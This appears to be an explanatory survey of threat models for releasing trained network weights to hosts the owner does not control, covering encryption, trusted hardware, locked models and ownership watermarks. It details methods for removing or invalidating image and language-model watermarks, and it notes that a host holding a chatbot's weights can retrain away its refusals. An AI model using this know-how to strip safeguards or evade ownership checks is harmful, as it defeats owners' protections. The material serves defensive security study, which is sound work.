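# Threat models for giving trained neural networks to untrusted hosts

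## Background on weights, hosts and threat models

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. A company that has trained one can keep it on its own servers and let customers send inputs and read outputs, which gives them black-box access. The company can also hand over the network itself to run on a machine the company does not control. This is a white-box release, even if the copy works only with a key.

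After a white-box release, the party that trained the network or holds the rights to it (the model owner) depends on the party that controls the machine (the host). The host might put the copy online as a competing service, or use it privately in ways the licence forbids. A staff member of either party might pass it on. To guard against these risks, the owner has to know what the copy contains, who can access it, and when it is unprotected.

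### What the copy contains

Every network has an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how many units each layer has, and which units feed which. The weights are the numbers that training sets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, describes a weight as the strength of the connection between two units, or "neurons". California's law on large AI developers, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

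A single neuron does very little. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias. With inputs 2.0 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.6, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is

0.8 × 2.0 + (−0.6) × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.4

The last step applies a function called ReLU, max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron outputs 1.4. If the first weight were 0.1 instead of 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, the sum would be 0.0 and the neuron would output 0. Different weights can produce different outputs from the same architecture, which is why a copy of the architecture alone is worth so much less than a copy of the weights.

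A layer does this for many neurons at once, computing y = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights and a thousand biases, and people usually call both "the weights". Inference means running the trained network on an input. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the answer. A language model repeats the whole pass for every word or piece of a word it writes.

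Most of the literature therefore focuses on protecting the weights. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018), a system for running networks on other people's servers, assumes that the architecture is public and only the weights and biases are secret. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes protecting the architecture and training data too, but identifies the trained weights as an attacker's most likely immediate target. Nevo and colleagues, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), give the economic reason: weights embody the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training, and in some cases whoever acquires them can use the full model at a tiny fraction of that cost. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

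A trained network can also be the starting point for another one. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, usually in smaller steps, so that a general model becomes good at a specific task such as reading radiological images. It requires the weights, or a service that fine-tunes on the customer's behalf. Distillation trains a new "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", and black-box access to the teacher, without its weights, may be enough. The difference matters when an owner tries to prove that another network was derived from theirs. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a method for tracing stolen image generators, covers copies that a thief has fine-tuned, pruned (by removing weights) or quantised (by rounding them). It excludes networks retrained from scratch and treats distillation as a boundary case.

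### Owner, host and user

Besides the owner and the host there is the user, who supplies an input and wants the output. Grover and colleagues give an example in which all three are separate. A firm has trained a network that identifies diseases in radiological images. It sells the service to hospitals and, because it has no data centre, rents space from a cloud provider. The firm is the owner, the cloud provider is the host, and the hospitals are the users. The firm wants to hide its weights from the cloud provider and the hospitals, while the hospitals want to hide their patients' scans from the cloud provider and the firm.

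Control is less clear-cut in a rented data centre. *CloakLM* (2026) describes a cloud operator that gives the model provider a virtual machine, where the provider runs its own software and trusts it. The hardware still belongs to somebody else. Another tenant who reaches the accelerator's memory over the management network, or a person in the building who plugs a snooping device into the server, may be able to read the weights without touching the provider's software. The cloud operator is therefore still the host, even though the provider, which owns the weights, controls the software. If the provider rents the machine only to serve its own staff, it is both owner and user.

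A person who runs a model on their phone is both its host and its user. *LoREnc* (2026), a scheme for protecting models on such devices, assumes that it is easy to inspect the memory and analyse the stored weights in this setting. A hospital that runs a licensed network on its own computer also fills both roles as an institution, but its staff have different levels of access. The radiologist sees a diagnosis on a screen, while the system administrator can copy the model file.

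A company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both owner and host. It still has to worry about thieves, but it does not have to trust a separate host.

### Why owners release weights at all

For many products, companies avoid this risk by keeping everything on their own servers, but some applications need answers faster than a distant server can reliably give them. Near-real-time inference must finish within a delay set by the application, often tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a network connection uses up part of that time and sometimes fails. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) lists vehicle systems that detect pedestrians, count passengers and spot road damage, along with language models that run inside a web browser. These networks are small because phones and cars have limited memory and power, and developers often compress them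 before shipping. They work without a connection and save the bandwidth of sending every camera frame to a server.

In health care and finance, the obstacle is often legal. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that regulations in both sectors typically restrict the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. If a hospital may not send its scans out, the network has to run at the hospital.

Releasing a copy also saves money. The owner no longer pays for the machine that answers each query, and the recipient can adapt a trained network instead of training one. Bengio and colleagues mention models that others have adapted for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes.

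Some developers choose to release their weights to everyone. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and that August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Alibaba and Meta have released the Qwen and Llama families. Bengio and colleagues place release choices on a scale that starts with models nobody outside the developer can use. The next levels are use through an app, access through code, fine-tuning on the developer's servers, and downloadable weights. The most open level is weights, data and code without restrictions. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source" because developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and code and may attach a restrictive licence.

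An open-weight model gives everyone white-box access, while the licensed copy in the hospital basement gives it to one party. Both are hard to take back. A hosting site can delete its copy of a public model, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The law also offers less help after release. *California SB 53* requires large developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish how they secure "unreleased model weights" against transfer by internal or external parties. It does not define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the term covers a copy held by a single customer.

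### What a threat model has to state

A protection can only be judged against a particular attacker, whom a threat model describes. The threat model specifies the asset, the attacker's access, goals and resources, and which parts of the system are assumed to be safe. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is a common vocabulary published by the American standards agency NIST. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include making a model fail or give wrong answers, as well as copying it. It classifies theft of weights as a privacy compromise.

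*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for language models, meant to keep the weights secret and intact. In its threat model, the attacker has the complete file and may copy it, inspect it and try to reverse-engineer it with any available tool, but has no decryption key. The server that distributes keys is assumed to be secure, and protecting it is out of scope. Under these assumptions, the format can protect the weights. But the threat model does not cover a hospital that runs the model under licence, because the hospital, or software on its machine, has to obtain the key.

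Other designs use different threat models. *LoREnc* assumes the attacker can read everything on the device except the keys, which are stored in protected hardware. It excludes leaked keys and physical side channels, through which an attacker infers a secret from signals such as a chip's timing or power consumption. It aims for practical resistance to known methods of restoring the weights and offers no cryptographic proof. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) assumes that an attacker on a third-party device may bypass the module that checks permissions. It also assumes that the owner is fully trustworthy and that authorised users do not intentionally share their keys.

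All three designs assume that the attacker never gets a key. That assumption is false for an insider, meaning someone who misuses legitimate access to the weights or the key, so the schemes' test results do not apply to insider attacks.

Grover and colleagues assume that only the server's processor is safe. The attacker may have taken over the operating system or may be listening on the wires between processor and memory. They exclude attacks that time the computation, hidden backdoors in the chip, and attempts to approximate the weights by querying the service many times.

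An attacker's goals and resources affect whether a defence is adequate as much as access does, but these papers discuss them less. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, describe an attacker who lacks the data, skill, time or computing power to train a network, or who does not want to accept the licence or pay the fees. Such a person will give up once copying costs more than the fee, but a foreign intelligence service will not. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that current protected hardware offers some security but was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. A chip might therefore be adequate for a phone app but not for a frontier model.

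### Encryption in transit, at rest and in use

"The weights are encrypted" can mean three different things, depending on the state of the data. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group, distinguishes data in transit (crossing a network), at rest (in storage) and in use (being processed).

In the hospital example, the owner sends the weight file over an encrypted connection and the hospital stores it encrypted on disk, so neither someone tapping the line nor a burglar who steals the disk can read the weights. But an ordinary processor needs the 0.8 to multiply 2.0 by 0.8, so when a radiologist opens a scan, the software decrypts the file and loads the weights into memory, where whoever controls the machine can read them. Encryption at rest therefore protects the weights from outsiders but not from the host, whose machine must decrypt them to run the network.

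Protection in use means keeping the weights hidden from the host while the network is running. The Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) calls this "the new frontier", in contrast to protection at rest and in transit, which is already common. Four terms come up often in work on protection in use.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it.

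Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a protocol that lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. For example, a model's owner could supply the weights and a hospital could supply a scan, and the hospital would get a diagnosis without either side seeing the other's input.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operating system and owner. The weights are unencrypted inside the TEE, so their protection there depends on the hardware rather than on the mathematics of a cipher.

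Remote attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running. The model owner checks the statement and only then sends the key or the weights over a channel that ends inside the protected area.

What any of these costs in speed is a separate dispute.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

The literature uses "white-box" in two senses, one of which describes what an attacker knows. In the NIST vocabulary, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and a black-box attacker has little beyond the ability to send queries. A host that holds the architecture and weights but has never seen the training data fits neither definition, and Vassilev and colleagues list this case under "gray-box". However, their section on white-box evasion requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters, and most papers on model theft use the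 term the same way.

The other meaning of white-box and black-box concerns what an owner must see to prove a theft. An ownership watermark is a mark that the owner puts into a model to recognise copies later. Lederer and colleagues call a watermark white-box if the owner has to examine the suspect model's parameters to find it, and black-box if the owner only has to send chosen inputs and look at the answers. They think white-box checks are often unrealistic and that this is why black-box ones are more popular.

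Both meanings can appear in the same paper. In *Membership is Ownership*, the thief has white-box access to the original because he stole it, and the verifier, such as a court, has white-box access to both the original and the suspect copy. The verifier has to get this access some other way, such as through a court order, and a host that keeps its copy on a private machine will not volunteer access.

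## What a host can do once it holds the weights

In a white-box release, the owner gives the recipient the model's architecture and stored weights, which may be locked. The recipient may pay for them or download them for free, and the owner can keep the training data. Someone who steals the file from the owner's server also gets white-box access, but the owner has not released the model.

### From query access to open weights

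The definition covers arrangements that give a host very different powers. The table compares them with two kinds of service in which the weights never leave the owner.

| Arrangement | What the other party holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only service | Answers | Send inputs, which the owner can log, limit and charge for |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from an adapted model | Change the model's behaviour with training data that the owner can inspect |
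| Weights sealed in a TEE | An encrypted file and the machine that runs it | Run the model, switch it off, and attack the chip |
| Locked weights | The architecture and a file that gives poor answers without the key | Copy, study and retrain the file |
| Licensed plain copy | Usable weights and a contract | Anything the hardware allows, at the risk of a lawsuit |
| Open weights | Usable weights, often with a licence | The same, along with everybody else |

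A customer of a query-only service can try to rebuild the model from its answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber write that the predicted labels alone are sometimes enough to make an almost identical copy. But each label takes a query, and *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020), a post on the CleverHans machine-learning security blog, explains that every query may cost money and makes the owner more likely to notice.

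A model's release starts when its weights reach a machine that someone else controls, even if a trusted execution environment (TEE) seals them there. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes devices that must pass remote attestation before they receive the model or its key. The host cannot read the weights by ordinary means, but it can experiment on the chip. A TEE that withstands an attacker who controls the operating system may still leak the model to one who measures the chip's power consumption.

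A host that holds locked weights can work on the file for as long as it likes. Oesch and colleagues distinguish three outcomes: an attacker copies the locked file, recovers usable weights, or keeps querying the device. A lock may make the copied file useless without preventing the other two.

Giving a host a licensed plain copy instead of a locked file removes the last technical barrier and leaves only the contract. Releasing the weights openly does not increase what any single host can technically do, but it means there are many more hosts and the owner no longer knows who they are.

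### Running, copying and changing the model

The simplest gain is free use. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018), a paper on attacks against watermarks, pointed out that someone with a model's parameters can query it without limit or fee and sell access to others, usually for less than the owner charges. The owner also loses the log of queries. A service provider can spot a customer who sends a million odd-looking inputs and close the account, but it can't see what a host does on its own machine.

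Copying the weights also takes almost no effort, and a host can disguise the copy. The neuron from the earlier example has weights 0.8 and −0.6 and a bias of 0.1, so it outputs 1.4 for the inputs 2.0 and 0.5. If the host doubles both weights and the bias, the neuron outputs 2.8. If the next layer originally multiplied this output by 0.5, the host can change that weight to 0.25, and the layer receives the same contribution as before, since 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7.

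Oesch and colleagues give the general rule. For a layer h = max(0, Wx + b) followed by z = Vh + c, choose any reordering P of the neurons and any set of positive scaling factors D, and store

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

A network's weights can be scrambled, in part by scaling them, so that the stored values change but the output stays the same. This has been proposed as a defence, because a device that rescrambles its weights at every start is harder to read through its power consumption. But a thief can use the same method to make a copied file no longer match the original. Rounding can break the exact equivalence, and the scaling does not work with some alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU.

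A host can also alter the model, by fine-tuning it for the host's own task or pruning it to make it cheaper to run. *PublicCheck* (2022), which proposes a way to check models that run in the cloud, considers a dishonest provider that saves money by serving a compressed version of a developer's model. Users then get a degraded model under the developer's name, even though nobody has leaked the weights.

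Through distillation, the host can train a new network, with new weights, to imitate the original, using its copy to label as many inputs as the training needs. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) applies this to locked hardware. An attacker with a working device can train a replacement on its outputs without breaking the key, and knowing the architecture gives the attacker a strong start. The replacement may also lose the owner's watermark. Lederer and colleagues note that most watermarking techniques were not designed to survive an attacker who trains a substitute on the model's outputs.

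The weights can also reveal something about the training data. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct training examples, often with a second network that generates realistic candidates. For a face recogniser, the result might be a picture of a person in the training set. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute article on open-source models, such attacks are harder without full access but still possible to some extent. Releasing the radiology network could therefore expose patients who have no contract with either the owner or the host.

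### Using the copy against the owner's service

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. Anyone who holds the weights can compute such changes directly using the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes.

For the original neuron, as long as its output is above zero, the gradient is simply the two weights, 0.8 and −0.6. To push the output down, the attacker lowers the first input and raises the second. Moving each by 0.1 gives

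0.8 × 1.9 + (−0.6) × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.26

instead of 1.4. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and many layers, but standard training software computes the gradient for all the inputs in one backward pass. Projected gradient descent, a common attack, takes many such steps and keeps the total change under a fixed limit. Someone with only query access has to estimate the slopes from the answers or train a substitute.

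If the owner's live service runs the same weights, an input that fools the host's copy will generally fool the service too. It may also fool a different network trained for the same task. A customer with a licensed face-recognition model could therefore develop an attack in private and use it on another customer's face-recognition door lock.

In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) tested whether an owner can keep a service running after its model leaks. Their system, Neo, trains several versions of a network, adding different hidden data to each version's training set so that they draw slightly different boundaries between classes. After a leak, the owner replaces the leaked version with another and adds a filter that rejects inputs that fit the leaked version suspiciously well. On tasks ranging from face recognition to cancer classification, Neo withstood seven to ten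 successive breaches. Attackers who adapted to the filter typically reduced that number by less than one. Earlier methods that the team adapted for comparison could not reliably recover from a single breach.

In these tests, the attacker had 10% of the original training data but only limited query access to each new version until the next breach. This setup fits an owner who runs the service and occasionally suffers a break-in, but not one who ships every update to its hosts, because each shipment gives the attacker the new version.

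Neo also leaves the leaked copy working for whoever has it. An owner can cancel a licence or stop issuing keys, but neither step erases usable weights from someone else's disk. Lederer and colleagues found that most papers on access control do not discuss how to manage and revoke keys. Replacing the model may also be impractical, because new training data can take years to collect. Shan and colleagues give the example of HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions that took 20 years to assemble. Even if an owner gathers new data and retrains, attacks computed on the old network may still work on the new one.

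### Four things an owner may want to protect

Whether a release has failed depends on what the owner wanted to protect. An owner may want to keep the weights secret, be paid for each use, or be able to prove where a copy came from. A chatbot's developer may care most about preserving the safeguards added in training, such as its refusal to help build a weapon.

A host can avoid paying for use of a model even when the weights stay secret. Suppose a hospital runs a radiology network in a TEE that works perfectly. If the licence charges per patient but nothing counts the scans, the hospital can process a neighbouring clinic's scans for free without learning any of the weights. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which proposes encrypting each weight separately, makes a similar distinction. It uses "model stealing" only for attacks that work out how a network separates its classes.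 In "model piracy", the attacker obtains the model and uses it as a black box, without needing to know what is inside.

An ownership watermark does not stop anyone from reading the weights or running a copy, but it may give the owner evidence in court if the host does not remove it. Lederer and colleagues describe an attack that erased two kinds of watermark using less than 1% of the original training data. They also cover a defence by Szentannai and colleagues with a much narrower aim. It rewrites a network so that it gives the same answers, but small changes to its weights ruin those answers. A pirate can copy and run such a network but will struggle to fine-tune it.

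Some designs protect the user but not the model's owner. Slalom, which Oesch and colleagues discuss, has a TEE pass the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator and check the results. Slalom can hide the user's inputs from the accelerator, but not the model's weights.

A host that holds a chatbot's weights can retrain it with nobody reviewing the data. More training can weaken the chatbot's refusals, because they come from the same weights as everything else it does. The host also avoids any filter that ran on the owner's server, since the filter is not part of the weights. If the host runs the chatbot unchanged, the trained refusals remain. Safeguards can also fail while the weights stay secret, because a customer with hosted fine-tuning can try to weaken the refusals without seeing the weights.

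### The locked model on a public platform

Much of the work on locked networks adopts a threat model concerned mainly with paid use. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020), the owner trains a network around a secret key and posts it on a public model-sharing platform. Anyone can download the network, but only a user whose chip contains the key gets accurate answers.

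The attacker therefore starts with the architecture and every stored number, and lacks only the key. Lederer and colleagues summarise the attacker's goal as either hosting a public service with the model or using it in a private environment. The owner can send test inputs to a public service, but a private copy may never answer queries from the owner or anyone the owner knows.

The attacker may also have some data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* that the 2020 paper gives the attacker part of the training set to test whether retraining can get round the lock. Alam and colleagues report that an attacker with a tenth of the data could bring a model locked by the 2020 method back to 82.43% accuracy on pictures of clothing. However, Li and colleagues add that retraining from a wrong key takes more computing than training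 from scratch.

Insiders are harder to fit into this threat model. The abstract of the 2020 paper refers to "potential attackers" and to authorised users with a trustworthy device, but neither it nor the summary by Lederer and colleagues mentions insiders. Li and colleagues describe their adversary as "a malicious end-user or insider" who has the architecture and all the parameters. This adversary needs no training data and can send chosen inputs to a working device and read its outputs. But the adversary cannot read the key, so their model does not cover an employee who issues keys.

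Other papers make different assumptions about whom to trust. *AuthNet* (2024), which builds the check for a secret token into the network, allows that a thief may get the model files through an insider accomplice, among other ways. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* assumes that licensed users keep their keys to themselves. This assumption is harder to accept because the paper also allows that a licensed user may be a curious competitor who picks apart the file.

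The 2020 model depends entirely on the chip that stores the key. According to *RBNN* (2021), many cheaper phones are unlikely to have secure key storage. The paper's locking scheme for small devices instead derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in a phone's memory cells.

How the attacker got the model also affects which defences are available. Lederer and colleagues call a copy legal if the owner distributed the model, for a fee or under a restrictive licence, and the recipient breaks the terms, for example by selling access to the model. They call a copy illegal if the owner offered only a paid query service and the attacker rebuilt the model from the service's answers. The rebuilt network has its own weights, so the owner needs a watermark that carries over through the answers. With a legal copy, the owner can also use marks written directly into the weights.

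A file stolen from a server falls between the legal and illegal categories, because the thief has no licence, as with an illegal copy, but holds the owner's exact weights, as with a legal one. For choosing a watermark, it belongs with the legal copies. In the 2020 threat model, the owner invites everyone to download the file, so the download is lawful and the breach begins when someone tries to use the model without a key.

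### Three borderline cases

An encrypted model file may be stored on the same device as its key. This is still a white-box release under the definition, but what the host can do depends on who can access the key. If an app can read the key from ordinary storage, whoever controls the device can read it too, and only has to decrypt the file to make a plain copy.

Protected key storage helps only if the decrypted weights stay protected too. Alam and colleagues point out that when software checks a product key only once, the unlocked model stays in memory afterward, where an attacker can take it. *Deep-Lock* requires the key for every query to avoid leaving an unlocked model in memory, but it still restores each weight to its original value before the network uses it. On an ordinary processor, a host that can watch the computation therefore has a new chance to copy the weights with each query.

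*Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), from the Austrian research centre SCCH, describes a project for production machines in which the encryption key comes from the machine's own hardware. This is meant to stop a competitor from copying the model and running it on a cloned machine. The genuine machine can still decrypt the model, so a factory that wants to extract the weights would attack that machine.

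Putting a model inside a phone app releases it to everyone who installs the app, even if the developer thinks of it as shipping a feature. *ModelObfuscator* (2023), a tool for disguising such models, rates reverse engineering of the app as far more effective than training a substitute or reading side channels, because the model is stored on the phone. Samsung Knox, the security platform on Samsung phones, lets developers encrypt a model and attach a usage policy. A service on the phone controls decryption and use, supported by TrustZone, the TEE on Arm processors. This moves the model from a plain copy towards a sealed one, but only on phones that have the service. If other phones carry the same model without protection, an attacker can take it from one of those.

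When a model's owner rents a cloud server and installs the model on it, the cloud operator is still the host. *CloakLM* describes how serving software loads the weights into the graphics processor's memory at startup and keeps them there in large continuous blocks. This layout is so regular that a raw memory dump can be enough to reconstruct the model. An earlier attack, Hermes, reconstructed networks without loss using only the traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor.

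Confidential computing extends the trusted execution environment (TEE) to the graphics processor. On Nvidia's current designs, it encrypts traffic to and from the graphics processor and restricts which software may read its memory. The weights in that memory remain plaintext, so *CloakLM* warns that someone who can probe the hardware may still recover them. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. According to *CloakLM*, most inference currently runs without confidential computing, so placing weights on an ordinary rented server is much closer to giving the operator an unprotected copy than a protected one.

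## The attacker who runs a copy as a public service

A public-hosting attacker runs an unauthorised copy of a model as a service that other people can query. The attacker wants income or users, so the service may charge for each answer or be part of a free app. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) calls this attacker an "unauthorized service provider", meaning a licensed customer who sells predictions without permission. Someone who stole the model file could do the same.

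The attacker has the architecture, the weights and enough servers to answer customers, and can alter both the network and the software around it. Namba and Sakuma assume that the attacker has only a small sample of training data, because anyone with plenty of data could train their own network and would have little reason to copy one.

A public service has to answer strangers, and the owner can pose as one. Ownership watermarks exploit this weakness.

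### Planting a watermark and checking for it

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, watermarked image classifiers in four steps:

1. The owner chooses trigger inputs that ordinary users are very unlikely to send. The team used 100 abstract pictures.
2. The owner draws a random label for each trigger. One of the abstract pictures got the label "automobile".
3. The owner trains the network on the ordinary data and the triggers together until it has memorised the odd labels.
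4. To check a suspect service, the owner sends it the triggers and counts how many answers match.

This works because a large network can memorise a hundred exceptions without becoming less accurate on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the watermarked network classified 93.81% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.42% for a network without the mark. The watermarked network matched all 100 trigger labels, while the unmarked one matched only seven.

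Seven is about what chance predicts. Because the owner drew the labels at random from ten classes, an unrelated network has a one-in-ten chance of matching each trigger, however it classifies the picture. It should match about ten. Suppose a suspect service matches 60, perhaps because the host has retrained its copy and damaged the mark. The probability that an unrelated network gives exactly k matches is

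P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 100. For k = 60 this is about 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴, and adding the probabilities of 61 to 100 matches raises it to about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁴. Even if the owner tested a million innocent services, the chance that any of them would match 60 triggers would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. A much weaker result would still be suspicious, since an unrelated network has only about a one-in-three-million chance of reaching 28 matches.

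This calculation holds only if the labels are random. Namba and Sakuma describe an earlier scheme that gave every trigger the same label, such as "airplane". An unrelated network that tends to classify strange pictures as airplanes would match most of them. Another scheme trains the network to classify adversarial examples correctly. Namba and Sakuma object that developers also do this to make their networks more robust, so the check may wrongly flag an honest developer's network. An owner who uses a scheme like these has to measure how often unrelated networks match, rather than assume one in ten.

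### Identifying a copy without triggers

An owner can also write a mark directly into the weights. In the first such framework, by Uchida and colleagues, the owner picks a secret list of numbers as a key and trains the network so that multiplying a chosen table of weights by the key gives a chosen result. The neuron from the earlier examples has weights 0.8 and −0.6. With the key (2, 1), the product is

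2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) = 1.0

and an owner who had chosen 1.0 in advance would recognise it. Doubling the neuron and halving the next layer's weight, as before, would change the product to 2.0 and defeat a check this simple.

A more basic problem is that the owner needs the weights to do the multiplication, and a public service returns only answers. The owner can get the weights only through a court order, a leak, or a copy of the model shipped to users in an app.

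An owner who planted nothing in the model before releasing it can still look for quirks the model already has. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes TRAP, which searches for a string of characters that makes the protected language model give a preset answer, while other models answer at random. TRAP needs no retraining, so it cannot harm the model's performance.

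It is hard to find a quirk that every modified copy shares and no unrelated model has. According to *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), TRAP misses copies that a host has fine-tuned or quantised. Ordinary questions can wrongly flag unrelated models, which have learned the same public facts and may give identical answers. The 2026 method limits the suspect model to a set of allowed answers, so that differences in wording do not affect the comparison. It selects its questions using a score computed from the protected model alone.

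Other methods train a classifier to recognise a model's writing style. New models appear all the time, but these classifiers can only choose from a fixed list of known ones, as *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) points out. Papers on language models tend to call both planted marks and natural quirks "fingerprints", a word that elsewhere means a mark that differs for each recipient.

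### Attacks on image watermarks, 2018 to 2021

Lederer and colleagues distinguish removing a watermark from invalidating it, which leaves the mark in the network but stops the check from working. Researchers first tried both attacks on image classifiers. Those results are now dated, but the attacks also apply to language models.

Adi and colleagues tested removal by fine-tuning. They gave the attacker as many training examples and as many passes over them as the owner had used. If the owner had included the triggers from the start of training, the number of matches stayed roughly the same under four kinds of fine-tuning. Marks that the owner had added to a finished network survived less well. In one test on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, replacing the output layer and retraining all the layers sharply reduced the matches.

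A thief could also try to overwrite the mark with a second one. When the team trained a new set of 100 triggers into a marked network and then fine-tuned the network, the original mark survived, but matches on the new set fell sharply.

Adapting the network to a new task did more damage. A CIFAR-10 network matched 72 of the 100 triggers after the team retrained it on a different collection of photographs. A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes matched 24 after retraining on CIFAR-10. Both numbers are far above chance. However, the team reattached each network's original output layer before the check, which an owner can't do to somebody else's service.

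Namba and Sakuma showed how a host can invalidate a watermark by filtering queries. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on 5,000 ordinary pictures. It rebuilds ordinary pictures well but strange ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt picture suggests a trigger. The host then classifies the rebuilt picture, which has often lost the logo or noise that made the trigger work. The method also flags a few ordinary pictures as triggers, because they set each of its two detection thresholds at a level that about 5% of ordinary pictures exceed.

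On CIFAR-10, the filter caught 98% of the triggers that had the word "test" stamped on them in grey, and rebuilding such pictures cut the matches from 100% to 7%. Triggers that used handwritten digits still matched every time after rebuilding, but pruning the network cut those matches to 1%. The team tried nine kinds of trigger on four image collections and found none that held up against both attacks on all four. It proposed using ordinary training pictures with wrong labels as triggers, because the host receives only the picture and can't tell that the owner expects a wrong answer.

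*SoK* (2021), a systematic test of image-classifier watermarks, then combined several attacks and removed every watermark it covered.

### Attacks on language-model watermarks

In a language model, the trigger is a prompt and the mark is an unusual reply. One scheme, Instructional Fingerprinting, trains the model to reply with a fixed phrase and a secret word when asked to decrypt a meaningless message. Nasery and colleagues attacked this scheme and nine others on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with about one billion and eight billion weights. Each model carried 16 or 128 marks.

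In their threat model, the host has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts. The host can change the model and its outputs, but cannot run another model of the same quality. The team counted how many of the owner's queries failed to verify the mark, and measured how much each attack lowered the model's scores on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, science questions and factual recall.

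| How the owner recognises the model | Schemes | The host's reply | Owner's queries that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised replies | Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, Implicit Fingerprints, FPEdit | Suppress the likeliest words | 100% |
| Memorised replies | EditMF | Suppress the likeliest words | 94% |
| Optimised, unnatural prompts | RoFL, ProfLingo, MergePrint | Refuse improbable prompts | 100% |
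| A statistical habit in the wording | Domain-Specific Watermark | Learn the habit and suppress it | 65% |

The host attacks memorised replies by blocking the model's few most probable choices at the start of every answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it has memorised "Paris" as the reply to a trigger, "Paris" gets a very high probability, so blocking the top few choices removes it.

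The owner can respond by accepting the secret word anywhere in the reply, so "The capital of France is Paris" still counts. The host can then draft several different answers, look for a word that keeps turning up, and make that word less likely. Against Instructional Fingerprinting, this attack reduced the share of marks the owner could verify from 100% to 12.5%.

Blocking the most likely words also spoils answers to ordinary questions, especially short factual ones. The host can limit the damage by intervening only when the model gives its next word an unusually high probability. With this change, every Instructional Fingerprinting mark failed, and the model lost less than 5% of its ordinary performance. An owner could train the marks in less strongly so that they stand out less, but fine-tuning would then erase them more easily.

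Prompts produced by an optimisation program are easier to catch because they look like gibberish. The host runs each incoming prompt through a small language model and refuses any that the model scores as too improbable. For RoFL, this filter separated the owner's prompts from real users' conversations almost perfectly.

With the Domain-Specific Watermark, the owner secretly picks, for each word, a "green" list of words that may follow it, then trains the model to favour green words on a subject such as medicine. The owner detects a copy by counting green words in its answers rather than looking for a fixed reply. But the preference also showed up in about 35% of the texts the model wrote from unrelated prompts. The host could work out parts of the lists by comparing the model's word choices with those of another language model, then make the model use green words less often.

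A success rate below 100% may not be enough for the host. If EditMF's 94% rate applied to a model with 128 marks, about eight marks would still verify. Eight correct secret replies could be strong evidence that the model is a copy if unrelated models almost never produce them.

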